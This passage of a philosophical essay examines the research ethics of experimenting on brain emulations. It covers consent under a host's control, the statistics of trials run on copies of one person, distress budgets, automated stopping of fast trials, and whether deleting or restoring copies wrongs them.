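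Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so hers could be reduced. If she could move to any of five independent hosts, she would depend less on her current one. A court order to keep her running would limit the company's discretion. Owning her hardware, as Sandberg suggests emulations might, would do both. She will always need a computer, so that part of her vulnerability would largely remain.

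Adults often make themselves vulnerable to others, such as their friends or the pilot of a plane. Chomanski points out that people don't usually depend on their friends for survival, and that passengers choose to board. An emulation can't accept or reject its dependence beforehand, because it doesn't exist yet. He compares its position to that of a very small child, except that the emulation may remain in that position for its whole existence and may have an adult's mind.

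In Chomanski's main thought experiment, a genie offers Balthasar the chance to bring a frozen embryo to life as a child. The child will carry a hidden device that lets Balthasar alone alter her mood, intelligence or personality, or kill her. Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world can be trusted to act justly, but not if people there enjoy cruelty. Chomanski concludes that whether it is permissible to create such a vulnerable being depends largely on how other people are likely to use their power over it.

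That is a better test for harm than for consent. Even if Balthasar would never press the button, the grown child may not know this, which gives her a reason to agree to whatever he asks. A well-meaning company has the same problem. The emulated woman can refuse freely only if she has good reason to believe nothing will happen to her if she does.

### What the rules for prisoners add

Prisoners depend on their keepers in a similar way. In the United States, Subpart C of the HHS regulations on human subjects adds safeguards for research on prisoners, because confinement may affect their ability to make "a truly voluntary and uncoerced decision". Subpart C would not cover an emulation, since it defines a prisoner as someone involuntarily confined in a penal institution, but several of its safeguards would work well for emulations.

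| Safeguard for prisoners | Equivalent for an emulation |
|---|---|
| Most board members have no other association with the prison, and at least one is a prisoner or a suitable representative. | Most members have no tie to the host, and at least one is an emulation or a suitable representative. |
| The advantages of joining are not so large, compared with ordinary prison life, that they impair the prisoner's judgement of the risks. | The host does not offer a better body, visits from relatives or extra running time on a scale that would do the same. |
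| Volunteers outside prison would accept the risks. | Volunteers who do not depend on the host would accept the risks. |
| Parole boards ignore participation, and prisoners know this in advance. | Participation has no effect on how long the emulation runs, and she knows this in advance. |
| Prisoners receive any follow-up care they need, whatever the length of their sentences. | The emulation receives any care she needs for as long as she runs. |

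Subpart C also limits HHS-funded research on prisoners to studies of crime and incarceration, prisons and the people in them, conditions that particularly affect prisoners as a class, or practices likely to improve the subject's own health or well-being. There is a narrow exception for some epidemiology. If the same rule applied to emulations, a study of why they become disoriented might qualify, but the epilepsy study would not unless the emulated woman had epilepsy herself and the drug was likely to help her.

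The limit on advantages would protect emulations less well than it protects prisoners. A review board compares the advantages of a study with the prison's general living conditions, which researchers do not usually control. An emulation's host controls nearly everything about her daily life. It could leave her alone in a silent grey room and offer her a window if she joined the trial. A window is a small reward, but she might accept terrible risks to get it. The board would therefore have to set a minimum standard of living for every emulation, whether or not she takes part in research.

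### Making a mind agree

A host can also change the mind that is deciding, which a prison governor cannot do. In Bradley and Saad's story, when Emma makes choices the company dislikes, its staff erase her memory, alter her parameters and test her again. She ends up with the values they want, and those values feel authentic to her. She would say warmly that she is happy to file taxes. Bradley and Saad argue that consent is morally objectionable if it rests on earlier deception and brainwashing.

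The philosopher Steve Petersen sees nothing wrong in making artificial servants who enjoy their work, if their desire to do it survives good reflective reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. Their first example is a talking cow that recommends its rump to diners and looks forward to killing itself to become their steaks. They blame the cow's creators for giving it so little self-respect that it values its life less than somebody else's meal. They also doubt that it can properly consent, because it has had no real opportunity to discover other values.

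Schwitzgebel and Garza find it harder to judge a sacrifice for a worthy cause. In their example, Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft designed to want, from its first moment, to dive into the Sun for science. Second Probe is raised by robot parents, goes to school, decides to become a solar scientist, and eventually makes the same dive for essentially the same reasons. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that Second Probe's choice is more its own, because it has had time to consider other ways of living. They would require designers to give any mind with a human-like capacity for reflection an extended opportunity to explore and perhaps change its values.

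By this standard, an unedited emulation is better able to consent than a mind designed for a purpose. The woman's values come from decades of ordinary life, much as Second Probe's come from school and work. If the company edits her to enjoy dangerous trials, it replaces part of that history with a preference it chose for her, and she becomes more like Sun Probe. Petersen's argument would not excuse this, because he defends creating a servant who is willing from the start, and the company would be overriding someone who had already said no.

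The company could also get a yes without editing anything. It could start many copies, vary the interviewer, the wording and the time of day, and keep a copy that agreed. If each copy independently has a probability q of agreeing, the chance of at least one yes from n copies is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a woman would agree to an experiment only 3 per cent of the time, a company that asks a hundred copies of her has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one yes. It could then show the review board a consent form signed by an unedited mind and not mention the refusals. To prevent this, the board would need a complete log of every time anyone started a copy of her and asked for consent.

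Selection can begin before the scan, with the choice of donor. Feygin and colleagues fear that an emulation could become dangerously powerful, so they would prefer a donor who is passive and averse to conflict. That may be sensible for safety, but such a person is also more likely to agree to things she doesn't want. A board concerned with consent would rather have a volunteer who is used to saying no to people in authority.

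### When a yes would count

An emulated person's agreement could be valid under the following conditions:

1. Nobody has edited her to make her more willing, and the board has a full record of her earlier runs and of any repairs to her mind.
2. She knows that she is an emulation, who controls her hardware and how many copies the study will start, and she can explain the study in her own words.
3. She has had days or weeks of ordinary life as an emulation before anyone asks.
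4. Each copy answers for herself and can leave without losing running time, company or comforts.
5. Somebody independent of the research team guarantees her conditions, and she has good reason to trust the guarantee.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because an emulation sees only what its host shows it. The company could simulate a lawyer who assures her that she is safe. Before the scan, her original might have agreed a password with her sister so the emulation could recognise a genuine visitor, but a host that can read her memories could find the password.

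If a review board can't confirm these conditions, it should still treat her refusal as final, since the pressures on her mostly push towards agreeing. It should give her agreement no more weight than a representative's permission, so any study that couldn't benefit her would be limited to minimal risk. Raising the dose until she convulses would far exceed that limit.

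## How should trials on thousands of copies be judged?

A research team might prefer ten copies of one person to ten different volunteers, although each copy would have to agree for herself. In an ordinary drug trial, the treated and untreated groups consist of different people, some of whom would have done badly anyway, so the team needs many subjects before such differences average out. A treated copy and an untreated copy start out identical. If only the treated one develops a tremor, it can't be because she was frailer to begin with or had slept badly that week.

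The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose a drug shifts scores on a memory test by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary. The team wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the 5 per cent level of significance. With unrelated subjects, the rule of thumb for mice, written out in full, gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63 per group

or 126 people altogether. (The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent.)

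Now suppose the team uses pairs of copies and gives the drug to one copy in each pair. Noise in the software pulls the two apart a little, so without the drug their scores would correlate at 0.95. If the drug has the same effect on every original, the team needs

n = 2 × (1 − 0.95) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 3.1

which rounds up to four pairs. This normal approximation is too generous for small samples, because four pairs are too few to estimate the spread reliably. A standard t-test would need about six pairs. Even so, twelve runs would do the work of 126 people.

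The team could try to raise the correlation to 1 by feeding both copies the same random numbers, so that they matched exactly until the drug acted. But brains are probably chaotic, so even a dose too small to matter medically could make the treated copy diverge from the other. The team could not use a single pair to distinguish the drug's usual effect from this chance divergence.

### What extra copies can't reveal

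The four-pair calculation assumes that the drug affects everyone equally, which few drugs do. Suppose a trial uses m originals and k pairs of copies of each. Let t be the spread of the drug's effect between originals, r the correlation within a pair and s the standard deviation of the scores. The standard error, roughly how far the trial's estimate is likely to be from the true average effect, is then given by

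squared standard error = t²/m + 2(1 − r)s²/(mk)

Running more copies increases k, which shrinks the noise within pairs but leaves t²/m untouched. Only more originals can reduce that part.

If s = 1, t = 0.5 and r = 0.95, a thousand pairs from one woman give a standard error of 0.50, as large as the effect the team is looking for. One pair from each of twenty people gives 0.13. Running fifty pairs from each of the twenty, a thousand in all, would reduce it only to 0.11. The team could reach the same precision with one pair from each of 28 people, giving the drug to 28 copies instead of a thousand.

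Rare side effects raise the same problem. If none of n independent subjects has a seizure, the true risk is probably below about 3/n. A thousand treated copies of one woman without a seizure would therefore suggest that her own risk at that dose is below 0.3 per cent. They would provide almost no evidence about the risk to a man with a different version of the ion channel that the drug blocks. Running more copies would not correct a mistake in the modelling software either, since every emulation would share it.

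Copies of one person are enough if the research question is about her, such as which of several drugs suits her as a patient. They may also be enough to show that a drug can cause seizures in a human brain. A team that wants to know what the drug does to people in general needs emulations of other people too.

### What should reduction count?

Reduction means using the fewest animals that will give a reliable answer. The numbers of animals, brains and separate sufferers are the same for ordinary mice but can differ for copies. The table lists several designs that would each detect the half-standard-deviation effect with 80 per cent power, calculated with the same values and normal approximation as before.

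| Originals | Pairs from each | Runs in total | Copies given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 22 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 9 | 3 | 54 | 27 |
| 8 | 21 | 336 | 168 |
| 7 or fewer | No number is enough | – | – |

A committee that counted originals would choose the design with eight originals, which puts 168 copies through the side effects. If it counted runs instead, it would choose the design with eleven originals, which exposes only eleven copies. If each copy can suffer, counting originals defeats the purpose of reduction, because it saves three scans but makes 157 more copies suffer.

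Counting runs is better but still crude, because one run may last a second and another a month. The most important measure is the total time copies spend suffering, weighted by severity. If every treated copy feels sick for two hours, the design with eleven originals causes 22 hours of nausea, while the design with eight originals causes 336.

Those hours have to be measured as the emulation experiences them. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed goes through an hour of pain in 3.6 seconds. It is hard to believe that a laboratory could cut the suffering to a thousandth by running the same brain states in the same order on faster processors, as it could if only clock time counted. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the duration of a good or bad experience should be measured objectively or as the subject experiences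 it. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, adds that a minute sometimes feels much longer or shorter than a minute, and that digital persons might differ dramatically from us in how they experience time. Simulated time is therefore only a first approximation to felt time, but a committee can read it off a log.

Counting time also points to a way to reduce distress that isn't possible with live animals. If an experiment on memory requires a frightening week of training, one emulated mouse could go through it, and the team could then make every copy from that mouse's state at the end of the week. Only one mouse would have lived through the training, though all the copies would remember it, which may itself be unpleasant.

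The total can't be the only measure, however, because it treats a hundred copies who each feel sick for an hour the same as one copy who feels sick for a hundred hours. Animal researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether to reuse an animal or use a new one, and Directive 2010/63/EU restricts reuse partly according to how severe the earlier procedures were. Beauchamp and DeGrazia's upper limit to harm would have to apply to each copy separately. A protocol should therefore state both the total time in distress and the worst that any one copy may go through.

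### Do identical pains add up?

Adding up the copies' suffering assumes that a second copy in the same pain makes things worse. The physicist Adrian Kent doubts the corresponding assumption that a second copy of the same good life makes things better. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), he imagines Alice, a terminally ill 21-year-old. Programmers have just enough time to scan her brain. They can then run the rest of her life as an emulation N times, or run one life for each of N different people in the same position. Every life would be equally good. The computers are sealed off from the world, and all the runs of Alice use the same stored list of random numbers, so she has exactly the same thoughts in each run.

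Kent finds no good reason to care whether the runs take place side by side or one after another. He finds it harder to decide whether N Alices are worth as much as N different people. He describes two intuitions that they are not. According to "replication futility", repeating Alice's life adds no value. According to "replication inferiority", N repetitions are worth less than N different lives.

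One argument for futility is that if experience depends only on how information is processed, several machines doing exactly the same processing perhaps produce one set of experiences between them. Kent also thinks one could accept that the runs are separate experiences and still see no value in repeating them. His case for inferiority relies more on his own reactions. He can't escape the feeling that a universe with a billion identical Alices would be less good to have created than one with a billion different people. If someone promised him an extra year of life as an emulation, he would be at best faintly grateful to hear that the year would also be replicated exactly. He does not claim to have a fully satisfactory answer.

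Kent discusses only lives worth living. If futility also held for suffering, a laboratory that had made one copy convulse could put a thousand more through identical convulsions without doing further harm. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues against this conclusion. He distinguishes "Duplication", the view that two identical conscious brains have two separate streams of experience, from "Unification", the view that they share one. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain creates no additional pain, so pain gives no reason against copying it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.

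Bostrom also uses cosmology to argue against Unification. If the universe is infinite, as he thought the data of the time suggested, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. Under Unification, nobody could then add to the pain that already exists, so an ethics concerned with suffering could not guide anyone's actions. The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom could find was by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagined surgeons gradually exchanging the matter of two identical brains until each had moved to the other side of the operating table. Zuboff concluded that the person had been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, regardless of which brain one says ended up on which side.

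Bostrom has the better case about suffering. Kent's muted gratitude for a replicated year is one person's reaction to the prospect of a benefit. A woman facing a month of nausea might likewise care little that replicas would go through it too, but each replica would still be sick for the month.

For exact duplicates, the dispute has little bearing on trial design, because an exact repeat yields no new data and reduction rules it out anyway. The exception is error checking. Engineers may run a calculation on two machines to catch hardware faults, and under Duplication this would double an emulation's pain. Bostrom's analysis suggests a way round the problem. He considers a computer in which every basic component has a twin but the signals merge again after each step. The two halves can't compute anything independently, so he counts one experience. He counts two if insulation separates the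 halves completely. (Between these cases, he argues, there could even be a fractional quantity of experience, which a review board would have no practical way to measure.)

Nearly identical copies matter more than exact ones, because every real trial would use them. Kent reasons that if exact repeats add nothing, repeats with tiny differences, such as a slightly different shade in one spot of the visual field, can add hardly anything. A company might extend this to fifty treated copies of one woman who all feel sick in much the same way. But it would need a measure of how similar two lives are and a rule for how much less to count similar ones. Kent asks whether anyone can supply these, and he warns that such measures, applied to people alive today, could become a way to dehumanise disliked groups. The company would also be claiming that the fiftieth copy's experience adds hardly anything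 while including her because she might react differently. This is not quite a contradiction, since small differences in a blood level could be informative even if the nausea felt almost the same. But without an accepted measure of similarity, a board should count each run in full.

### When another run costs almost nothing

The expense of ordinary experiments restrains researchers whether or not they care about ethics. A laboratory has to buy, house and feed a thousand mice, and a company has to find and pay a thousand volunteers. A team that already has a brain scan needs only some computer time to run the thousandth copy, so expense would restrain it less.

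In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a world populated by emulations, Hanson (2016) assumes that people will understand brains too poorly to redesign an emulation usefully, apart from a limited set of tweaks. He describes an economy that has found a thousand useful ones. If nobody understands brains well enough to design such tweaks, someone will have to find them by altering copies and seeing what happens. If one alteration in ten thousand is useful and each test takes one copy an hour of subjective time, finding a thousand would take ten million hours, or more than 1,100 years of experience, nearly all of it lived by copies whose alteration did nothing or made them worse. Ten thousand machines running at a thousand times human speed would finish the search in an hour.

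In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) suggests that emulations' values might change very quickly if someone altered minds by crude means, such as an equivalent of psychoactive drugs or even torture, and could restart each attempt from the same saved state. He does not advocate this, and he suspects that ordinary human values vary enough to make it unnecessary. But he thinks that if such experiments worked, someone would probably carry them out.

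In Bradley and Saad's fictional story about Emma, the composite emulation, one stage of testing takes about ten million years of her time and just under two calendar years. They also cite a real example of the attitude behind such testing. In 2024, researchers used a supercomputer to simulate the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease, and remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on human subjects, have no limitations. The remark may be harmless for that model, but habitually thinking this way would be dangerous in a laboratory whose models had become detailed enough to feel something.

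In a blog post published alongside his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Sandberg observes that institutions find it easier to treat simulations as morally unproblematic, since this avoids work and conflict. Once people have decided that something doesn't matter, they are reluctant to change their minds.

Since cost doesn't limit the number of copies, a review board could set a budget for distress instead. The protocol would set the maximum number of felt hours in distress, and the software would block further runs once the team had used them up. To get more hours, the team would have to show how much the extra runs would improve the answer. This would expose the weakness of a request to go from twenty pairs to a thousand with the same twenty originals, since 980 more copies would take the drug to reduce the standard error only from 0.13 to 0.11. Searches for useful alterations need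 such a budget even more than drug trials do, because there is always another alteration to try and therefore no natural sample size.

### One original for every trial

The ease of copying would also encourage laboratories to keep using the same person. Kent points out that scanning a brain would probably take far more resources than copying the result, and that engineers would have to optimise an emulation only once. Hanson expects that the first few people to be emulated might have a lasting advantage in the labour market, partly because they would have a proven record, and that billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost all the jobs. Scientists would have a further motive, because after a hundred trials on the same woman they would know her normal reactions in detail, just as they know those of the standard strains of laboratory mice.

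The Belmont Report's principle of justice forbids researchers to choose subjects because they are available or easy to manipulate, and a stored scan is as available as a subject can be. The case of Henrietta Lacks is a partial precedent. Her doctors in Baltimore took cells from her tumour in 1951 without her consent. The cells multiplied indefinitely in culture, and laboratories all over the world have used them ever since. Her family learned of this only in the 1970s. Because cells in a dish feel nothing, the injustice was to Lacks and her family, but with an emulation the copies would be victims as well.

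Who carries an unfair burden depends partly on whether the copies are the same person. If they are all in some sense still Alice, then Alice suffers in every trial while everybody else gets the medicines. Kent raises a related point about benefits. As a matter of "cosmic justice", he says, it seems unjust to give Alice N good lives when N people could have had one each. The complaint is more serious if she gets N months of nausea instead. If each copy is a separate person, none bears more than her share. But the researchers have still drawn all their subjects from one group, whose members share a childhood and a face, because that group was convenient. The Tuskegee doctors did the same with one community of poor farmers.

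Relying on copies of one original can be unfair to patients too. If a laboratory tests a drug only on copies of a healthy 30-year-old man, the drug will be tuned to his brain and may work badly for women, children and old people. Recruiting more originals and running fewer copies of each would make the trial both fairer and statistically stronger.

Using copies of one willing person in many studies can be defended. A woman whose sister died of epilepsy might want to give far more to this research than other people would, and her copies might share that wish. The Belmont Report doesn't require every citizen to take an equal turn as a research subject, and using reluctant strangers' scans to spread the burden would be no fairer. But this argument applies only to someone who is eager, and it doesn't excuse a laboratory that never looked for anyone else. A board should ask why the team chose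 this original and how many studies already use her. It should also limit the total asked of her across all studies, because modest requests from fifty laboratories could add up to a heavy burden.

### Stopping a trial that outruns its monitors

Investigators in large clinical trials usually appoint a committee to review the results at set intervals. It can stop the trial if the treatment is doing harm, if it has clearly worked, or if there is no longer much chance of a useful answer. It may meet every few months, which is often enough when patients take a drug for years.

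At a thousand times human speed, an emulation lives through nearly seventeen hours in one minute. A technician who needs ten minutes to notice an alarm, understand it and press a button has left the copy in that condition for about a week. If the alarm goes off just after everyone has gone home and nobody returns for eight hours, she has endured it for eleven months. With many copies in the same state, the exposure before anyone intervenes is

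felt time = speed × delay × number of copies

For a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed, a one-minute delay means almost two years of felt time.

A board could use the formula to set a speed limit. If it will accept at most one hour of unplanned distress across all copies, and a person needs one minute to stop the trial, then a trial with twenty copies may run no faster than three times human speed. That would give up much of the advantage of emulation, so teams will want software to stop trials instead.

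The software can keep up with an emulation at any speed if it checks each simulated second before calculating the next, as a careful team would when running the first human emulation. Besides seizure activity, the warning signs might include a racing simulated heart or brain activity that researchers have linked to pain in living subjects. An emulated person should also have a stop button that works without anyone's approval. An emulated mouse can't use one in the same way, but the team could give it a safe corner and treat a retreat there as a signal.

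The program should pause the copy as soon as it finds such a sign, and the team can diagnose the problem later. Emulations have a great advantage over other subjects because they can be paused. Doctors can't suspend a volunteer's seizure while they consult a colleague, but a paused copy experiences nothing, however long the discussion lasts. A false alarm therefore takes some of the team's time but does the copy little harm, so the program can be set to respond to very faint signs. Whether anyone may delete the copy afterwards is a separate question.

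An automatic check will miss kinds of distress that its programmers didn't anticipate, so the protocol also needs a fixed limit on how long any copy runs before a person reviews the recording. The limit might be ten subjective minutes for the first copy at a new dose, and longer once several copies have run safely. Hanson expects emulated societies to use short-lived copies for jobs such as auditing, and an emulated monitor could watch a fast trial at its own speed. But she would depend on the same host as the subjects, so her working conditions would need protection too.

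If the team starts a thousand copies at once, they might all finish a month of treatment in 43 minutes, before anyone has analysed the first result. Even perfect monitoring of each copy wouldn't stop the trial as a whole in time. The team should start the copies in batches, for instance one pair, then five, then twenty, and examine each batch before starting the next. If the drug harms the first pair, the team can then cancel the rest. Even with a day's wait between batches, the trial would be much shorter than one in human patients, which would take years.

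Testing the data repeatedly during a trial raises the chance of a false positive. A team that tests for a benefit five times, each time at the usual 5 per cent level, has about a 14 per cent chance of finding one even if the drug does nothing. With ten tests, the chance rises to about 19 per cent. Statisticians correct for this by making each test stricter. With five equally spaced tests, the team can stop for success only if a result is significant at about the 1.6 per cent level, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent. Stopping for harm shouldn't have to meet any such standard. If three of the first five treated copies beg to be let out, that is reason enough to stop without starting the other twenty to make the finding significant.

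## May researchers damage or delete copies?

The two sets of rules differ most over what researchers may do with the copies after a trial stops. Human-subjects rules forbid a study that researchers expect to kill a participant, while animal rules accept painless killing as a normal end to a study and sometimes require it.

### How the animal rules treat killing

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) sets detailed rules for killing laboratory animals. Article 6 requires that a competent person kill them with minimum pain, suffering and distress, and an annex lists the permitted methods. Staff may give any of the listed animals an overdose of anaesthetic. They may break a rodent's neck only if it weighs less than a kilogram, and they must sedate it first if it weighs more than 150 grams. The directive counts an experiment as a "procedure"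 if it may hurt a mouse as much as a needle would, but it does not count killing a mouse solely for its tissues.

Article 13 requires researchers to avoid death as the end-point of a procedure as far as possible. The rule is more about suffering than killing, since the preamble gives the severe suffering before death as the reason and recommends killing the animal sooner, at a humane end-point. Where a lethal end-point is unavoidable, the procedure must cause as few deaths as possible, so the number of deaths also has some weight.

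The directive's *Chapter III Procedures* also covers what happens to animals after an experiment. A veterinarian or another competent person decides whether to keep an animal alive. Under Article 17, staff must kill it if it is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain. Under Article 19, member states may allow rehoming if the animal is healthy enough, poses no danger to public health, animal health or the environment, and will be properly looked after.

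Much of the reasoning behind these rules doesn't carry over to emulations. Staff kill a mouse in lasting pain because they have no other sure way to end the pain, but they could pause an emulated mouse at once and then try to repair the damage. Pathologists often need a dead animal to examine its organs, but software can record every simulated neuron while the emulation keeps running. If regulators applied Article 17 to emulations word for word, laboratories would have to delete animals they could repair. An emulated mouse would also be easier to rehome than a beagle, since it carries no diseases and needs only a pleasant simulated enclosure and computer time.

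### Pausing, restoring and deleting

Pausing a copy takes no experience from it. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth imagines a patient whose surgeon plans to cool her brain to 10 degrees Celsius. Her neurons will stop communicating, and for an hour she will technically meet most of the legal requirements for death, but her doctor expects her to wake as she would from ordinary anaesthesia. A paused emulation is in a similar position, but its pause can last much longer. If it is paused for thirty years, its friends may have died by the time it resumes.

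Restoring a copy to an earlier state erases whatever it has lived through since the team saved that state. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel describes Shriya, a conscious AI person with a robot body, who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a five-month-old backup. To the restored Shriya, it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she will have to retake her knitting course. If the backup had been from when she was five years old, the accident would have been much more like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel suggests that death may be a matter of degree for such beings.

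Restoring a copy to an earlier state includes a deletion, though it sounds gentler than deleting her. If a team restores a copy to her nine o'clock state at noon, it ends the branch that lived through the morning and starts another from the nine o'clock file. For the first branch, this is the same as if the team had started a second copy at nine and deleted the first at noon.

Deleting one copy while others run takes away her memories since the split and her future. The others keep the memories from before the split, but those are lost too if a team deletes the last copy. A running copy is the last only if no saved file remains, so erasing a file can matter even when nobody is using it. Schwitzgebel thinks a villain who deleted Shriya's backup would wrong her by putting her at risk, even if she never needed the backup.

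Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad for several connected reasons: it may involve suffering, and it always irreversibly ends experience and identity. But he said emulations can have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", in which they lose only their memories since the last backup. Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press release for his article on the ethics of emulation, includes a separate question about killing one version while others run.

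Some deletions are not deaths of any kind. Sandberg recalled switching off his office computer and realising that he was deleting a neural network. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolic networks of the bacteria he was stepping on, but that a complex enough one might be worth caring about.

### Why restoring a copy doesn't undo its pain

Suppose a laboratory saves the state of an emulated mouse, gives it painful shocks for an hour, and then restores the saved state. It does this a hundred times, with a different pattern of shocks each time. The restored mouse has no injuries and no fear of the cage, but the computer has still simulated a brain in pain for a hundred hours. If the emulation is sentient, a mouse felt all of that pain.

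A surgeon could make the same excuse for giving patients a paralysing drug instead of an anaesthetic, and afterwards a pill that erased their memories. The patients would feel the operation but later report that it had been comfortable. Article 14 of the European Union's directive already bars part of this practice for animals. Laboratories may not give an animal a drug that stops it from showing pain unless they also give adequate anaesthesia or pain relief. According to the preamble, reports should also reflect the severity an animal actually experienced, so a laboratory should still record the hours that restoring a backup has erased.

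Article 16, on reusing animals, would need rewriting because one of its conditions, a full return to health and well-being, would not limit the reuse of emulations. A living mouse needs time to recover and may never do so fully, which limits how often a laboratory can use it. An emulation restored from a backup would meet the condition immediately each time.

Restoring a subject to an earlier state still has value as treatment, because it can spare the subject lasting fear and damage. When the subject is an emulated person, however, it also erases the memory of the only witness who could complain, so a review board should require the team to keep recordings of the erased hours.

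### A lesion, six hours and a deletion

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing part of a temporal lobe, and they want to know how much they can remove without harming the patient's speech. A research team could study this by copying an emulated man who lives in a simulated flat. The team silences some neurons in the copy's left temporal lobe and tests him for six hours on naming objects and following stories. He feels no pain, but he is frightened when he can't find the word for a kettle. The team then deletes him and leaves the original running.

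If each branch is a new person, the team has injured a man's brain and then killed him. He loses the decades he might have lived, just as the man in the flat would if the team deleted him instead. The philosopher Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity leads to a similar conclusion. He thinks that both men continue the consciousness of the man who existed at noon, but become different selves once their experiences differ. He prefers methods of uploading that destroy the original brain, because a surviving original would be a branch that still had to die.

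The copy can object to being deleted even though he would never have existed without the experiment. At six o'clock he exists, and the team must choose between deleting him and letting him continue. Likewise, parents who conceived a child to obtain a donor heart could not excuse killing the child by saying that they would otherwise have had no child.

Derek Parfit's work suggests a milder verdict. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argues that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which one person can have with several successors. Kent explains that, on this view, our future selves are essentially the same person as us only insofar as their thoughts will be closely correlated with ours. The philosopher Eric Olson, who thinks that people are biological organisms, describes how others apply this idea to uploading. On their view, the uploaded person's mental properties would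 resemble and be caused by the original's, just as a person's mental properties today resemble and are caused by yesterday's.

Parfit compares being on a branch that is about to end to taking certain sleeping pills. Someone who takes one may stay awake for a while but, the next morning, remember nothing of the last half-hour before he fell asleep. During that half-hour he is on a branch that will soon end, yet few people would say that he dies when he falls asleep. By the same reasoning, the man with the lesion survives as the man in the flat and loses only an afternoon.

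Other philosophers allow for several instances of one person. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have many instances, as a book has many copies. He points out that this conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity, which treat the mind as a particular thing. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* permits branching by distinguishing a type from its tokens, such as a word from its occurrences on a page. On either account, deleting one instance might not destroy the person, just as burning one copy doesn't destroy a novel. But the instance in the laboratory, unlike an abstract object, can be frightened by forgetting the word for a kettle.

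Kent is cautious about assuming that psychological continuity is all there is to personal identity. Before anyone understood genetics, people in some societies could reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant only acting and being accepted as one. The discovery of DNA then revealed a further fact, genetic parentage, that many people care about. A science of consciousness might likewise reveal that a person can have only one successor, but that discovery would come too late for any copies that laboratories had already deleted.

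Someone who thinks only experience matters would ask how the six hours felt. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we no longer exist. The European Union's directive comes close to this view when it grades the severity of procedures by pain, suffering, distress and lasting harm. It puts procedures in which the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic in a separate category, "non-recovery". Laboratories may reuse an animal in a non-recovery procedure but not in a severe one.

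If only the six hours matter, the team does nothing wrong by deleting a copy who has spent a happy afternoon doing puzzles. It would also have a reason to lie to him about the deletion, to make him less afraid. But the same reasoning would permit researchers to kill an ordinary volunteer painlessly in her sleep if nobody else would be upset, which no review board could accept. The view is more plausible for a mouse, which probably has no long-term plans, though killing it could still deprive it of more good days.

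The verdicts change with the details of the case.

| Case | Each branch is a new person | The person survives in other copies | Only the experience matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours, with the other man still running | A brain injury followed by a killing | Six frightening hours, then the loss of an afternoon | Bad because he is frightened |
| Ten years before the deletion | A killing | Much closer to a death, because ten years of his life are lost | Depends on how good the ten years were |
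| No other copy or saved file | A killing | A death, because nobody continues him | The deletion itself does no harm |
| Nobody tells him about the deletion | A killing and a deception | A lost afternoon and a deception | Better, if he is less afraid |

Treating deletion as a minor loss could also lead laboratories to give their riskiest experiments to emulated people because they seem to have less to lose. Schwitzgebel describes a similar problem in rescues. He imagines firefighters who can save either two ordinary humans or two AI people with seven-month-old backups, and suggests that the firefighters should probably save the humans. But he adds that if irreplaceable humans always come first, the AI people don't have fully equal rights.

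A board can avoid much of this dispute, because the team has no scientific need to delete the copy. The team made the lesion by changing numbers, so at six o'clock it can restore the old ones. The surrounding connections may have adapted by then, and the man may need help to recover. He could go on living, though the board would still have to decide whether to allow the injury and the fear.

### Storing copies instead of deleting them

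If the team can't afford to keep him running, it could save his state and stop him. If the file needs ten bytes for each of 100 trillion connections between neurons, it would take up a petabyte, or a thousand terabytes. With tape at five dollars a terabyte, storing him would cost $5,000 and storing a thousand copies would cost $5 million, not counting maintenance of the archive.

The laboratory has to save the copy's final state. It would need much less storage if it kept one starting state, along with a record of the lesion, every input and every random number, and recalculated the final state whenever it wanted to restart him. But a board should not accept this method, because the calculation would put him through the same six hours again.

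Storage removes the objection that deletion is irreversible, but it doesn't give the copy a future. If nobody ever restarts him, he loses as many years as if he had been deleted. BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand a right to run from time to time. A laboratory that stores a person instead of killing him should grant something like that right. It should set a date for restarting him, repair the lesion before then, and set aside money for his computer time. Having to fund each copy's life would also give teams a reason to make fewer copies.

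There is a strong case for storing an emulation that a flawed scan has left badly damaged, because pausing it can spare it suffering while engineers look for a repair. Live Science reports that it is uncertain whether scientists may store such emulations and try to make a better version. If each branch is a separate person, a better version made from a corrected scan would be somebody else, and the damaged emulation would still need treatment.

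Storing a copy also creates a risk that deletion avoids, because a thief could copy the file and run the emulated person in any conditions for any length of time. Some people might prefer deletion to that risk, and a copy who can understand the choice should make it himself. An emulated mouse would benefit more from a few pleasant weeks in a simulated enclosure than from a century in storage.

### Agreeing in advance to deletion

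Live Science calls it an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful or even lethal experiment, assuming staff will delete the suffering copy and replace it with a backup. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out, on the grounds that some activities are never acceptable for science. But Sandberg noted that views about unacceptable suffering and risk have changed over time.

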